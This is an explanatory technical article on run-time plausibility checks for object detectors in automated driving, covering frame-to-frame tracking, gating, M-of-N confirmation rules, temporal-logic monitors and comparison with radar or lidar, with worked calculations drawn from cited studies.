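# Run-time plausibility checks for neural network outputs using temporal tracking and redundant sensors

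## What is a run-time plausibility check, and which errors is it meant to catch?

A run-time plausibility check tests the output of a neural network while the network is in use. The main application is automated driving, where a neural network finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in sensor data many times a second. A much simpler program compares each result with the network's output from moments before, or with another sensor's measurements at the same place, and raises a warning when they conflict. Much of the check's appeal is that it requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings, since engineers cannot review millions of learned weights the way they review ordinary code.

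An automated vehicle whose camera delivers ten images a second is driving behind another car. In the first image, the network detects the car 30 metres ahead. In the second it reports an empty road, and in the third it detects the car again at about the same distance. A car can't disappear and return that quickly, so the second output is almost certainly wrong, and a few lines of code can detect the error. Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* includes such code. The researchers ran a standard network on security-camera footage and saw the box around a car flicker in and out between consecutive images. They wrote a rule that checks the last ten or so images and raises an error if the car appears in some of them but not others.

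That rule fires at the third image, once the car has reappeared. Detecting the error at the second image would be more useful on the road, but only past and current data are available then. The network may have missed the car, or a lorry may have just pulled in front of it. Even in hindsight, people can disagree about whether the gap counts as an error. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) lists this case, an object perceived in all frames but one, as a question testers have to settle. They may count the gap as an error, or deliberately ignore it if they can prove that losing one frame doesn't affect the driving task.

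### From a frame to a list of objects

A frame is one camera image, or one sweep of a lidar or radar, and usually 10 to 30 arrive each second. The detector is the neural network that turns a frame into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a size. Classic detectors work in two steps, as Motro and Ghosh explain in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019). The network first scores many overlapping candidate regions by how likely each is to contain an object. A single car produces high scores in many neighbouring regions, so the software then keeps only the highest-scoring region in each overlapping group. Some newer detectors output the final list directly, including the one that Taherin, Cano and colleagues use for their main results in *Albireo* (2026).

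The detector outputs a set of boxes with class labels and confidence scores. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes each 3D box with seven numbers: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. These numbers don't include speed. Some detectors also estimate speed, but it is often calculated by comparing positions across frames, so a box that wobbles can make a parked car appear to move.

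Before passing the list on, the software discards every box that scores below a threshold (Taherin and colleagues set it at 0.5). If our car scores 0.55, 0.48 and 0.56 in three successive frames, it disappears from the list in the second frame and returns in the third, even though the network's estimate has hardly changed. *COVTrack++* (2026) attributes flickering detections to this filtering, which removes the weaker detections when confidence varies between nearly identical frames.

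Frames can come from cameras, lidars or radars. A camera records brightness and colour in fine detail but not distance, which the network has to estimate from appearance. Motro and Ghosh put the error of the best camera-based vehicle detectors of 2019 at several metres. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a cloud of points in space. The points give accurate distances but are sparse far away. A radar uses radio waves and produces a coarser picture, but it can measure how fast an object is approaching or receding from the frequency shift of a single echo. A lidar or radar return is therefore evidence that something is at a certain place even before any network has classified it.

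### The errors

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, distinguish four kinds of error, and *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) adds the wrong class:

- A miss, or false negative, is a real object that the detector does not report.
- A ghost, or false positive, is a reported object that does not exist.
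- A wrong position puts a real object in the wrong place. Buerkle and colleagues take about 1 metre as the size at which this typically becomes dangerous, because the vehicle may then assign a car to the wrong lane or believe that a pedestrian is off the road.
- A wrong velocity leads to a wrong forecast of where the object will be. Their benchmark is 3 metres per second, roughly the difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian.
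- A wrong class is, say, a cyclist whom the detector labels as a pedestrian.

The line between a position error and a miss or ghost is not sharp. If the reported box is too far from the real car, a comparison can't match the two and counts the single error as both a miss and a ghost. The cutoff depends on a convention. *Modeling Perception Errors* quotes one that counts a detection of a car as correct only if the overlap of the two boxes is at least 70% of their combined area. For a pedestrian, 50% is enough.

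Buerkle and colleagues regard misses as a danger and ghosts mainly as a loss of comfort, since a ghost makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily. This seems to understate the danger of ghosts slightly, because a needless hard stop on a motorway also endangers the drivers behind. Misses, however, are hard to notice. *Failing to Learn* (2017) points out that a ghost often makes the vehicle stop or swerve, which the test driver can then flag. An overlooked object may produce no such sign, and the detectors of that time also produced many more misses than ghosts.

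### Transient and persistent errors

For a plausibility check, the duration of an error often matters more than its kind. A transient error lasts one or a few frames, while a persistent error, which some papers call permanent, repeats over many consecutive frames. The two have no natural boundary, so researchers set one based on what the vehicle can tolerate. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) starts from a critical reaction time of about half a second, which is 15 frames at 30 frames a second, and counts an error as persistent if it appears in at least 10 of those frames.

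Half a second is a sensible order of magnitude for how long an object must go undetected before the error becomes dangerous, and neither of the following examples gives much reason to worry about a single missed frame. In the highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds (four frames at ten frames per second). Emergency braking then came 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. In a worked example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), it takes more misses to cause a crash. The tracker, a program that keeps a record of objects from frame to frame, drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

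How long an error lasts also affects whether a check over time can detect it, because such a check compares the detector's current output with its recent output. If the detector misses a car in one frame out of ten, the gap is inconsistent with the other nine. If it never reports the car, its output is wrong but consistent, so the check finds nothing. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) similarly warns that anything that makes the output change less will raise scores that measure consistency between frames, even if it reduces accuracy. Duration matters for velocity errors too. A reported speed that jumps for one frame implies an impossible acceleration, but a speed that is always 5 metres per second too high does not, and can be detected only by comparing it with the object's changing position.

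Motro and Ghosh reject the assumption that errors occur independently in each frame, which would make long runs of them very rare. A detector that fails on one view of an object will probably fail on the next, because the two views are nearly identical. In their example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, a car that the tracker has followed for some time disappears for three time steps, probably because it is far away and its black surface absorbs the laser light, and then returns.

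They work out what a tracker should believe during the gap. Say it was 99.9% sure of the car beforehand, and the detector misses a present car 5% of the time. If misses are independent, three in a row have a probability of 0.05³, or 0.000125, when the car is there, and of 1 when it is not. Bayes' rule then gives

0.000125 × 0.999 / (0.000125 × 0.999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.11,

so the tracker all but concludes that the car has gone. If misses tend to follow one another, three in a row are far less surprising, and under the correlation that Motro and Ghosh assume the belief stays at 0.875. The car, of course, was there all along.

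### The 2017 proposal

Plausibility checks were in use before they were applied to neural networks. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) mentions two that work whether or not the system being tested is a neural network: one compares the curvature of a vehicle's path with the sideways acceleration the vehicle can sustain, and the other looks for objects whose shapes overlap in space.

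*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) proposes such checks for a learned, camera-based detector that helps a self-driving car avoid collisions. The paper is about the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The argument's top-level claim is that the remaining risk from the detector's shortcomings is acceptable. The paper then reviews the evidence that could support this claim: how well the training data cover the world, what the network has learned, how uncertain it is, how it performs in tests, and finally, measures at run time.

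A plausibility check is a run-time measure that can take two forms. Engineers can track results over time, since an object in one frame should appear in the adjoining frames until it is out of view. Or they can compare the results with data from another sensor, such as radar or lidar reflections. Run-time measures in general must use secondary channels that the learned function does not use.

Burton and colleagues say only that the checks "may mitigate" insufficiencies that "occur spontaneously for individual frames". They give no thresholds and no experiment, and they promise nothing about persistent errors. For tracking, that caution follows from how the check works. For the comparison with radar or lidar, they seem more cautious than necessary, because an echo from a car that the detector never reported conflicts with the detector's output in every frame. Whether a second sensor catches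 persistent errors in practice has to be tested, and the 2017 paper doesn't do this.

### Do outputs really flicker?

The proposal assumes that neural networks make spontaneous errors in individual frames. Two 2019 studies measured such errors on ordinary video, mostly with image classifiers, which name the object in an image without locating it.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, sampled video at 15 frames a second and measured how often a network that classified one frame correctly also classified a neighbouring frame correctly. Agreement fell as the time between frames grew, and more accurate networks were more consistent. The researchers also checked whether the failures resembled adversarial examples, which are images altered by tiny, calculated amounts to fool a network. Fewer than 0.01% of the failing pairs had pixel values similar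 enough to qualify. Neighbouring frames that look the same to a person can therefore differ considerably in their pixel values, and the output can change without tampering.

A network's output can change between frames because the scene has changed, for example if the camera jerked or the dog turned its head. To control for this in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) had four people review the frames and discard pairs that did not look alike. That left 3,139 groups of similar frames, each within about 0.3 seconds of a central one. They scored each network on the worst frame of every group. Accuracy fell by a median of 16 percentage points on one dataset and 10 on the other. Three detectors, which made errors in box positions as well as labels, lost a median of 14 points of mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors. One of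 them fell from 62.8 to 48.8.

Scoring a classifier on the worst of about twenty frames is a severe test, since one bad frame makes the whole group count as wrong. Shankar and colleagues note that the best classifiers tested by Gu and colleagues lost only about 3% in accuracy over the same 0.3 seconds. These bad frames are rare and surrounded by good ones, which is the favourable case for a plausibility check.

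Newer networks still flicker. In 2024 Wang and colleagues tested eleven three-dimensional detectors on recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company. Their stability index multiplies the steadiness of the confidence score by the average steadiness of position, size and heading, so that 100 means no fluctuation. The detectors scored between 80.5 and 84.9 for vehicles and between 62.0 and 74.7 for pedestrians. Feeding a detector four successive lidar sweeps instead of one helped a little; CenterPoint, a widely used model, rose from 80.5 to 81.7 on vehicles. In the vehicle results, stability and accuracy correlate at about 0.83 across the eleven detectors, which hardly supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the two have no evident correlation. The main exception is TransFusion, which adds camera images to lidar and is the most accurate detector on vehicles but ranks seventh in stability.

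The newest figures are from September 2026. Taherin and colleagues ran the YOLO26x detector on 200 dashcam clips at five frames a second. In 61% of the frames that the detector processed, at least one object that the system had already confirmed found no matching detection. For two other detectors the share was 56%. This is not a flicker rate. One lost object in a crowded street is enough to count the frame, and some of the objects had surely driven off or disappeared behind something. But many were still there. When the system filled such gaps with a predicted box instead of dropping the object, its average precision rose from 0.577 to 0.617, which would be hard to explain if most of the predicted boxes had stood on empty road. (Part of the gain may come from later frames, because a dropped object has to be confirmed afresh when it returns.)

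### Confidence, plausibility and risk

A run-time plausibility check tests a detector's output against information that the network did not use to produce it, such as the previous frame or a radar echo. This separate check is needed because the confidence score that the detector attaches to each object comes from the same network and the same frame as the detection. Shankar and colleagues show a fox that a detector labels correctly in one frame and as a sheep in a nearby one, with a confidence above 0.5 both times.

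Geissler and colleagues distinguish plausibility from measurement uncertainty and risk. Measurement uncertainty is the statistical inaccuracy of a sensor reading, as when a car is measured to be 30 metres away, give or take 20 centimetres. Plausibility is trust in a hypothesis, such as that the car exists, and it comes from comparing information with prior expectations or other sources. Risk concerns how likely an event is and what harm it would do. An output can be implausible without carrying any risk. If a car parked behind a fence disappears from the detector's output for one frame, a monitor should flag it, but the vehicle can keep driving. *Explaining Unreliable Perception* therefore counts a miss as hazardous only inside a defined region of interest. Buerkle and colleagues say that no universal threshold can separate safe from unsafe errors in position or speed, because the threshold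 depends on the situation.

### When the monitor is wrong

Buerkle and colleagues use the term "primary channel" for the full chain from the sensors through the detector to planning and vehicle control. A simpler component, the monitor, runs the plausibility checks on this channel's output. The monitor can also make mistakes, either by warning when the detector was right, which is a false alarm, or by giving no warning when it was wrong. Precision is the share of warnings that are justified, and recall is the share of the detector's errors that trigger a warning.

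The more accurate a detector is, the harder it is for a monitor to be useful, because a larger share of its alarms are false. Suppose a detector produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The monitor flags 80 of the wrong outputs and 1% of the 9,900 correct ones, which makes 99 false alarms. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 80 out of 179, or about 45%. If the detector improves until only 10 outputs are wrong, and the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, the monitor catches 8 errors and raises about 100 false alarms, so its precision drops to about 7%.

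Low precision reduces what Buerkle and colleagues call the vehicle's availability, because the vehicle keeps reacting to problems that do not exist, while low recall lets real errors through to the planner. Designers can trade one for the other by making the check more or less sensitive. Recall also depends on which errors the testers counted. Buerkle and colleagues concede that a monitor simpler than the primary channel can detect only a subset of its errors. Their 2021 experiments concentrated on wrong positions and wrong speeds, and high recall on those errors does not indicate how many missed pedestrians the same monitor would find.

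## How does tracking objects across frames expose an error?

A detector that processes each frame on its own does not link the car at 30.5 metres in one frame to the car at 30 metres in the next. A tracker makes that link and keeps a record of each object, called a track, which holds the object's estimated position and velocity. Without this history, a check cannot detect that an object has disappeared or made an impossible jump.

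### The tracking loop

*3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) describes a simple tracker that needs no training of its own. In each frame, a filter predicts where every tracked object should be. An association step matches these predictions to the detector's boxes, and the filter corrects each track using the box matched to it. The tracker then starts tracks for new objects and deletes the tracks of objects that have disappeared.

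The filter is usually a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object through noisy measurements, which stores an estimate and its uncertainty. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses eleven numbers for each object's estimate. Seven describe the box, and the other four record how far its centre and heading moved since the previous frame. The filter predicts the next frame by applying the same movement again, which assumes constant velocity. Over a tenth of a second, the predicted position is off by only 3.5 centimetres even for a car braking at 7 m/s².

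Suppose a car was 30.5 metres ahead in the last frame and the distance is shrinking by 5 metres per second. At ten frames per second, the filter predicts a distance of 30 metres for the next frame. The prediction has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres and the detector's measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, so the difference between the prediction and the measurement has a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 metres.

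The tracker now needs a gate, the region around the predicted position within which it accepts a detection as the same object. It divides the gap between measurement and prediction by the standard deviation and squares the result. If the detector reports the car at 32 metres, the squared distance is

((32 − 30) / 0.5)² = 16.

The tracker rejects this measurement because its score is above 6.63, the limit that 99% of correct measurements fall below if the errors follow a normal distribution. The gate extends about 1.3 metres to either side of the prediction. Most gates test several measurements together, and the limit rises with their number. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017) compares four numbers per box and sets the limit at 9.49, which 95% of correct measurements should fall below.

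After the rejection, the old track has no detection and the box at 32 metres has no track, so the tracker opens a tentative track there.

By design, the gate rejects 1% of correct measurements. A vehicle that follows 20 objects at ten frames a second makes 200 comparisons each second, so treating every rejection as an alarm would produce about two false alarms per second. A monitor therefore needs either wider limits or rules that consider several frames.

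A detection at 30.4 metres would have scored 0.64 and passed. In the update, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement, and it moves further when the prediction is less certain. Here the measurement's weight would be 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.64, so the new estimate would be 30.26 metres.

When several boxes lie near several predictions, the tracker must pair them. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016) uses the Hungarian method, which finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. The cost can be a lack of overlap between boxes, as in the baseline tracker of *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced Waymo's public driving recordings. That tracker accepts a pair only if the overlap is at least half of what the two boxes cover together. A car 4.5 metres long can therefore be up to 1.5 metres ahead of its predicted position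 and still match, but a pedestrian 0.6 metres deep can be off by only 0.2 metres.

When no detection matches a track, the track coasts, meaning the tracker continues it by prediction alone. The time allowed for coasting varies widely. *SWTrack* (2024) deletes a track after four unseen frames. *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018), a radar paper, gives the usual limit as two time steps, but its own method continually updates the probability that the tracked object exists and ends the track when this falls too low.

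The Waymo baseline keeps a score between 0 and 3 for each track. Each detection adds its confidence to the score, and each miss subtracts 0.3. A car at the maximum score takes ten consecutive misses to reach zero, while a box detected only once, with a confidence of 0.5, takes two.

The tracker's deletion rule limits the length of the detection gaps a monitor can recognise. If the tracker deletes the car's track after two misses and the car is detected again in the next frame, the tracker starts a new track, and the monitor has no information linking it to the old one.

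### Objects that flicker, appear briefly or change class

Tracking makes it easy to generalise the flicker rule from Stanford DAWN's early work. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020), the developer supplies a way to identify an object across frames, a list of attributes that should stay the same, such as the object's class, and a time T. An object may make at most one transition between present and absent within any window of T seconds. If a car leaves the scene and returns within T, or enters and leaves again within T, the rule flags an error.

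For a gap in an existing track, the rule could look like this:

```
at each new frame, for each track k:
    if k has a detection now, but had none in the previous frame:
        gap = time since k's last detection
        if gap < T:
            flag k as flickering
```

The rule for brief appearances applies the same test to presence instead of absence. When the detections of a new track stop, the rule checks whether they lasted at least T seconds. Both rules depend on the tracker assigning correct identifiers. Kang and colleagues checked 50 alarms from the brief-appearance rule by hand and traced six to a wrong identifier rather than the detector.

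The choice of T depends on the application. For heart recordings, Kang and colleagues use 30 seconds, because European cardiology guidelines require at least that much signal to diagnose an irregular rhythm. No guideline exists for cars in traffic. A longer T catches longer gaps, but it also flags a car that really did pass behind a bus for half a second. The frame rate matters too. Kang and colleagues left the flicker rule out of their tests on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, because the data had only two frames a second. At that rate, a car going 20 metres per second moves 10 metres between frames.

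The monitor has to allow for objects that really do leave the picture. One way is to ignore objects near the edges of the image. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) instead derives the permitted exits from the training data. Its method divides the image into regions and records, for each class, every sequence of regions that a labelled object passed through over a few consecutive frames, with "gone" as an extra region. In the paper's six-region example, a labelled truck moves from region 2 to region 5 and then leaves. The monitor therefore accepts a truck vanishing from region 5 but reports an abnormal loss if one vanishes from region 2, because no labelled truck left from there.

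The dictionary also stores the range of sizes for each step, so a box that suddenly grows beyond that range raises an alarm. However, the monitor flags anything absent from the training data as an error, so a truck that turns into a side street the training vehicle never passed would probably cause a false alarm.

A class change can be as harmful as a disappearance. In the fatal 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, several sensors on an Uber test vehicle had detected the pedestrian, but the software kept reclassifying her and so could not predict her path. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) cite this case in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* to support a rule that a new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. If that is too strict, they suggest requiring the correct class in at least four out of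 five frames.

An ordinary tracker can hide such a change. Chen and colleagues point out that standard trackers pair only objects of the same class, on the assumption that the detector's class is right. When a car's label changes to van, the tracker records a car disappearing and a van appearing. Chen and colleagues' monitor pairs objects without using their class, then compares the classes, which reveals the change. One-to-one pairing without the class might match the wrong neighbours, so the monitor lets a box pair with several others.

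In six consecutive KITTI frames used by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the error that tracking exposes depends on how boxes are paired across frames. The detector labels one object cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist. At the first switch to pedestrian, the box stays about 210 pixels wide, so only the label is wrong. At the second, the width drops from 212 to 107 pixels, and the new box nearly coincides with a separate pedestrian box from the previous frame, apparently drawn around the rider alone. The detector seems to have missed the cyclist at this second switch while still reporting the rider. The researchers assigned the identifiers by hand, and they gave the rider's box the cyclist's identifier, which made the miss look like a class change.

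### Checking the motion history

An object can be present in every frame, keep its class and still move impossibly. Buerkle and colleagues test for this with two successive frames and some school physics. Each frame supplies a position, a speed and a heading for every object. From the two frames, separated by an interval δt, the monitor calculates

acceleration = (second speed − first speed) / δt
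turn rate = (second heading − first heading) / δt

It then uses the first position to predict where the object should be in the second frame. An object travelling straight ahead covers a distance of v·δt + ½·a·δt², where v is the first speed and a is the acceleration just calculated. The full formula adds a sideways term for turns.

The monitor raises an alarm if any of three values is too large:

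- an acceleration or deceleration above 7 m/s²;
- a turn rate above 90 degrees per 0.2 seconds;
- a gap between the predicted and the measured position.

Before each comparison, it subtracts the margin that measurement errors could explain. This margin largely determines how small an error the check can find.

Consider a transient speed error. A car drives at a constant speed, and in the second frame the detector reports a speed that is wrong by dv. The calculated acceleration is dv/δt, although the true one is zero. Each speed is uncertain by 1 metre per second, so the difference between two of them is uncertain by √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 metres per second. The monitor raises an alarm when

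(dv − 1.41) / δt > 7, that is, when dv > 7·δt + 1.41.

At ten frames a second, δt is 0.1 seconds and the threshold is 0.7 + 1.41, or about 2.1 metres per second. This is below the 3 metres per second that Buerkle and colleagues regard as typically dangerous. Two thirds of the threshold comes from measurement noise, so a faster sensor would lower it only a little, to 1.76 metres per second at 20 frames a second. Below about four and a half frames a second, the acceleration test alone would miss an error of 3 metres per second, though the position test takes over at longer intervals.

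The noise margin also prevents false alarms when a car brakes hard. In an emergency stop on a dry road, a car can decelerate at more than 7 m/s², the limit above which motion counts as physically impossible. At ten frames a second, the margin adds 14 m/s² to that limit, so the monitor raises no alarm.

The limit on turning is loose. At ten frames a second, and with the 10 degrees of heading uncertainty that Buerkle and colleagues assume, an object's heading can jump by about 59 degrees between frames without raising an alarm. The test will still catch a box that flips from front to back.

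Only the position test can detect a constant speed error. If the reported speed is 5 metres per second too high, the predicted position overshoots by half a metre in a tenth of a second. For a car at 20 metres per second, the uncertain heading alone can shift the predicted position sideways by 35 centimetres, so even a half-metre overshoot is hard to tell from noise. Buerkle and colleagues find that the smallest detectable error therefore grows with the object's speed for most of the range, while a longer interval between frames typically makes smaller errors detectable.

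Comparing two frames can't show which one is wrong. If the reported speed goes from 20 to 25 and back to 20 metres per second, the monitor raises an alarm at both changes, even though the output is correct at the second. Buerkle and colleagues allow for a related delay in their evaluation by counting an error as detected if the alarm comes in the same frame or the next.

### How many frames are enough?

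A monitor or tracker can also use an M-of-N rule, accepting an object only if the detector reported it in at least M of the last N frames. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) calls this the standard model for starting radar tracks and uses M = 3 and N = 4. If V stands for a detection and X for none, the sequences VVV, VVXV and VXVV start a track. After VXX or VVXX, three detections in four are no longer possible, and the tracker clears its record.

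The probabilities are easy to calculate if each frame is independent of the others. Take a real object that the detector finds in 90% of frames, and a rule of three of five. The object passes if the detector reports it three, four or five times:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991.

The factors 10 and 5 count the ways to place the detections among the five frames. If the detector reports a ghost at a given spot in 5% of frames, the same sum is 0.00116, so the rule accepts the ghost in about 0.12% of windows.

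Neighbouring windows share four frames, so these acceptances come in clusters. At ten frames a second, the ghost would newly pass the rule at that spot about once every two and a half minutes. Without the rule, the detector would report it every two seconds on average.

The price is delay. The third detection can come no earlier than two frames after the first, which is 0.2 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second covers 4 metres in that time. Under the same assumptions, other rules compare as follows:

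| Rule | Accepts the real object | Accepts the ghost | Earliest acceptance after first sight | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 5% | 0 s | 0 m |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.73% | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| 3 of 4 | 94.8% | 0.05% | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% | 0.3 s | 6 m |

The tracker usually accepts an easy object at the earliest possible time. Under the three-of-five rule, it accepts 81% of such objects 0.2 seconds after they are first detected and 97% within 0.3 seconds. A hard object, such as a distant pedestrian that the detector finds in only half of the frames, passes in 50% of windows.

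Engineers who compare trackers measure the same quantities in simulation. *A Computationally Efficient Likelihood Approximation for Target Tracking in Time-Varying Multipath Channels* (2026), a sonar study, reports how often a tracker confirms a real target, how often it confirms a track when no target is there, and the mean time to confirmation. The mean covers only runs in which the tracker confirmed the target, so a tracker that never finds the difficult targets can still have a short mean time. The mean time is therefore of little use without the confirmation rate.

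Some trackers use several thresholds. In *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025), a track starts as tentative, becomes accepted once it has enough recent detections, and becomes confirmed at a higher count. The tracker outputs only confirmed tracks. It drops accepted and confirmed tracks when their count falls below a separate, lower threshold, so a confirmed car doesn't disappear from the output as soon as its count falls below the confirmation threshold.

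All the percentages above assume independent frames, an assumption Motro and Ghosh reject. The three-of-five rule offers much less protection than the table suggests against a reflection that produces the same ghost in frame after frame.

### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Rules in plain English leave questions open. Skysong Innovations, which markets inventions from Arizona State University, gives this example on a page about monitoring perception systems: if the detector labels a cyclist with more than 70% probability, the probability must not fall below 60% in the next five frames. If the cyclist disappears from the detector's output in the third frame, there is no probability to compare with 60%. The rule has not literally been broken, but few engineers would accept that as a pass.

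A temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how things change over time, and each formula has one exact meaning. Older temporal logics, such as signal temporal logic, describe a fixed set of signals, for example speed and brake pressure, but the number of objects in an object list changes from frame to frame. *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic. Its formulas can refer to every object or some object in a given frame, use each object's class and confidence, and store the frame in which an object was selected so that the object can be compared with itself in later frames.

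In a slightly simplified notation, the cyclist rule becomes

□ ∀a@x. (class(a) = cyclist ∧ P(a) > 0.7) → □ (frame − x ≤ 5 → ∃b. (b = a ∧ P(b) ≥ 0.6))

The box □ means "in every frame from here on", and ∀a@x means "for every object a in this frame, and call this frame x". P is the confidence. The end of the formula requires that, up to five frames later, there is an object b with the same identity as a and a confidence of at least 0.6, so a cyclist who disappears violates the rule. To allow disappearances, the engineer replaces the end with "every b that is the same object as a has a confidence of at least 0.6", which holds even when the cyclist is absent.

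Software must then evaluate such formulas while the vehicle drives. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor for this logic and an extension that can also describe boxes and their overlaps. The monitor keeps a short queue of frames, as long as the formula requires, and evaluates the formula each time a frame arrives. If a formula refers to later frames, the monitor must wait for them. At ten frames a second, the cyclist rule as written could take half a second to evaluate. The monitor can avoid this wait if the rule refers to past frames instead ("every confident cyclist of the last five frames must still be here").

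Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two rules in a driving simulator, using a standard detector and tracker. In one scenario a cyclist crosses a dark road, and in the other a partly hidden pedestrian steps out. The first rule requires that any object detected away from the edge of the image with a confidence above 0.8 was also detected in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. Like Stanford DAWN's rule, it flags a flickering car only when the car reappears. It would also flag a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

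The second rule requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. The published formula seems to contain an error. It holds for an object a if the previous frame contains some object b such that, *if* b is the same object as a, their boxes overlap enough. Any b that is a different object satisfies this trivially, so the formula can never fail when the previous frame contains two or more objects. Replacing "for some b" with "for every b" would fix it.

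The evaluation measured computing time, not how many errors the rules found. Checking one frame took about 7 microseconds with two objects, 14 to 23 with five, and 540 to 630 with ten. Even the longest time is under 1% of the 0.1 seconds between frames. But the time rose about thirtyfold when the number of objects doubled from five to ten, whereas comparing every pair of objects should take only four times as long. If that growth continued, a crossing with 40 objects would take around half a second or more per frame. For rules as simple as these two, a program that looks up each object by its identifier would avoid this growth.

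Hekmatnejad and colleagues extended the language into Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. It can describe how regions overlap in two and three dimensions, so users can write rules that objects must not "teleport" between frames or that every box must contain at least one lidar point. One of their formulas requires each new object to exist in the next two frames. Under another, an object that leaves the image on the right may return within a second only from the right.

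This expressiveness makes checking an arbitrary formula PSPACE-hard, which in practice means that the worst cases can take exponentially long. The researchers therefore identify a restricted set of formulas that can be checked in polynomial time, and their tool works offline, on recordings. Unlike a monitor in a vehicle, it can also check a dataset's labels, and it found inconsistent ones in KITTI's ground truth.

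*Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) combines the spatial part of the logic with regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, and applies the result to sequences of frames. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drop the object list. They argue that turning sensor data into objects and properties requires extra learned modules that are often slow and brittle, so their formulas compare embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents an image. In robot manipulation tasks, their monitors agreed well with what actually happened. A drawback for road traffic is that an engineer can't see at once what a distance between two embeddings means, as they can with a rule like "a car must not vanish for one frame".

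### Raising an alarm or repairing the output

When the detector misses a car for one frame, a monitor can report the gap, or the tracker can fill it by coasting, which means putting the car back in the object list at its predicted position. A report signals to the planner that something is wrong but leaves the car missing from the list. Coasting lets the planner brake for the car, but the planner can't distinguish the predicted box from a measured one unless the tracker marks it as predicted.

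Most of the monitors described here raise an alarm but do not act on it. Buerkle and colleagues restrict their work to detection and suggest that a separate planning monitor could respond, for example by assuming the worst case for the doubtful value. Radic (2023), in *Exploring Runtime Monitoring Techniques in the Automotive Domain for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, ran monitors alongside the emergency braking of a small robot vehicle. These monitors were also passive and served mainly to find faults in the system.

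Kang and colleagues' software can repair outputs by adding a missing box, for instance at the average of the car's positions in nearby frames, or by replacing an odd class with the object's most common one. Averaging across a gap requires a frame from after the gap. That frame is available to Kang and colleagues because they use recordings to produce better training labels, but a vehicle on the road doesn't have it yet and must extrapolate from past frames.

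Coasting can also hide missed detections from the monitor. If the flicker rule reads the object list after the tracker has filled the gaps, it finds no gaps. The rule should therefore read the detector's own output, or the tracker should record when each track last had a real detection.

How long a track can usefully coast depends on how fast the prediction goes wrong. Suppose that the speed estimate is off by 1 metre per second and the car brakes at 7 m/s² just as the detections stop. After t seconds, the predicted position is off by up to

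1 × t + ½ × 7 × t².

The position error is about 14 centimetres after one frame at ten frames a second, nearly 1 metre after four frames, and 4.5 metres after a full second. If an error of 1 metre counts as dangerous, coasting is reliable for about 0.4 seconds in this bad case. For a car that keeps its speed, the error would take a full second to reach 1 metre.

Meanwhile the gate widens, because the tracker's prediction becomes less certain. Once the combined standard deviation has grown from 0.5 to 1 metre, the previously rejected detection at 32 metres scores 4 instead of 16 and passes. A detection of a neighbouring car might also pass, and the track would then continue on the wrong vehicle without a gap for the flicker rule to detect.

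Better motion models extend the limit somewhat. In *Towards Accurate State Estimation*, Nagy, Werghi and colleagues (2025) report that the drift is worst for objects that are distant or hidden for a long time. Running several motion models at once can reduce the drift but takes more computing time. Their filter instead adapts a single model to the object's motion. On KITTI and Waymo recordings, it tracked about as well as the multi-model version, ran 1.72 times as fast on average, and did better on very distant and long-hidden objects.

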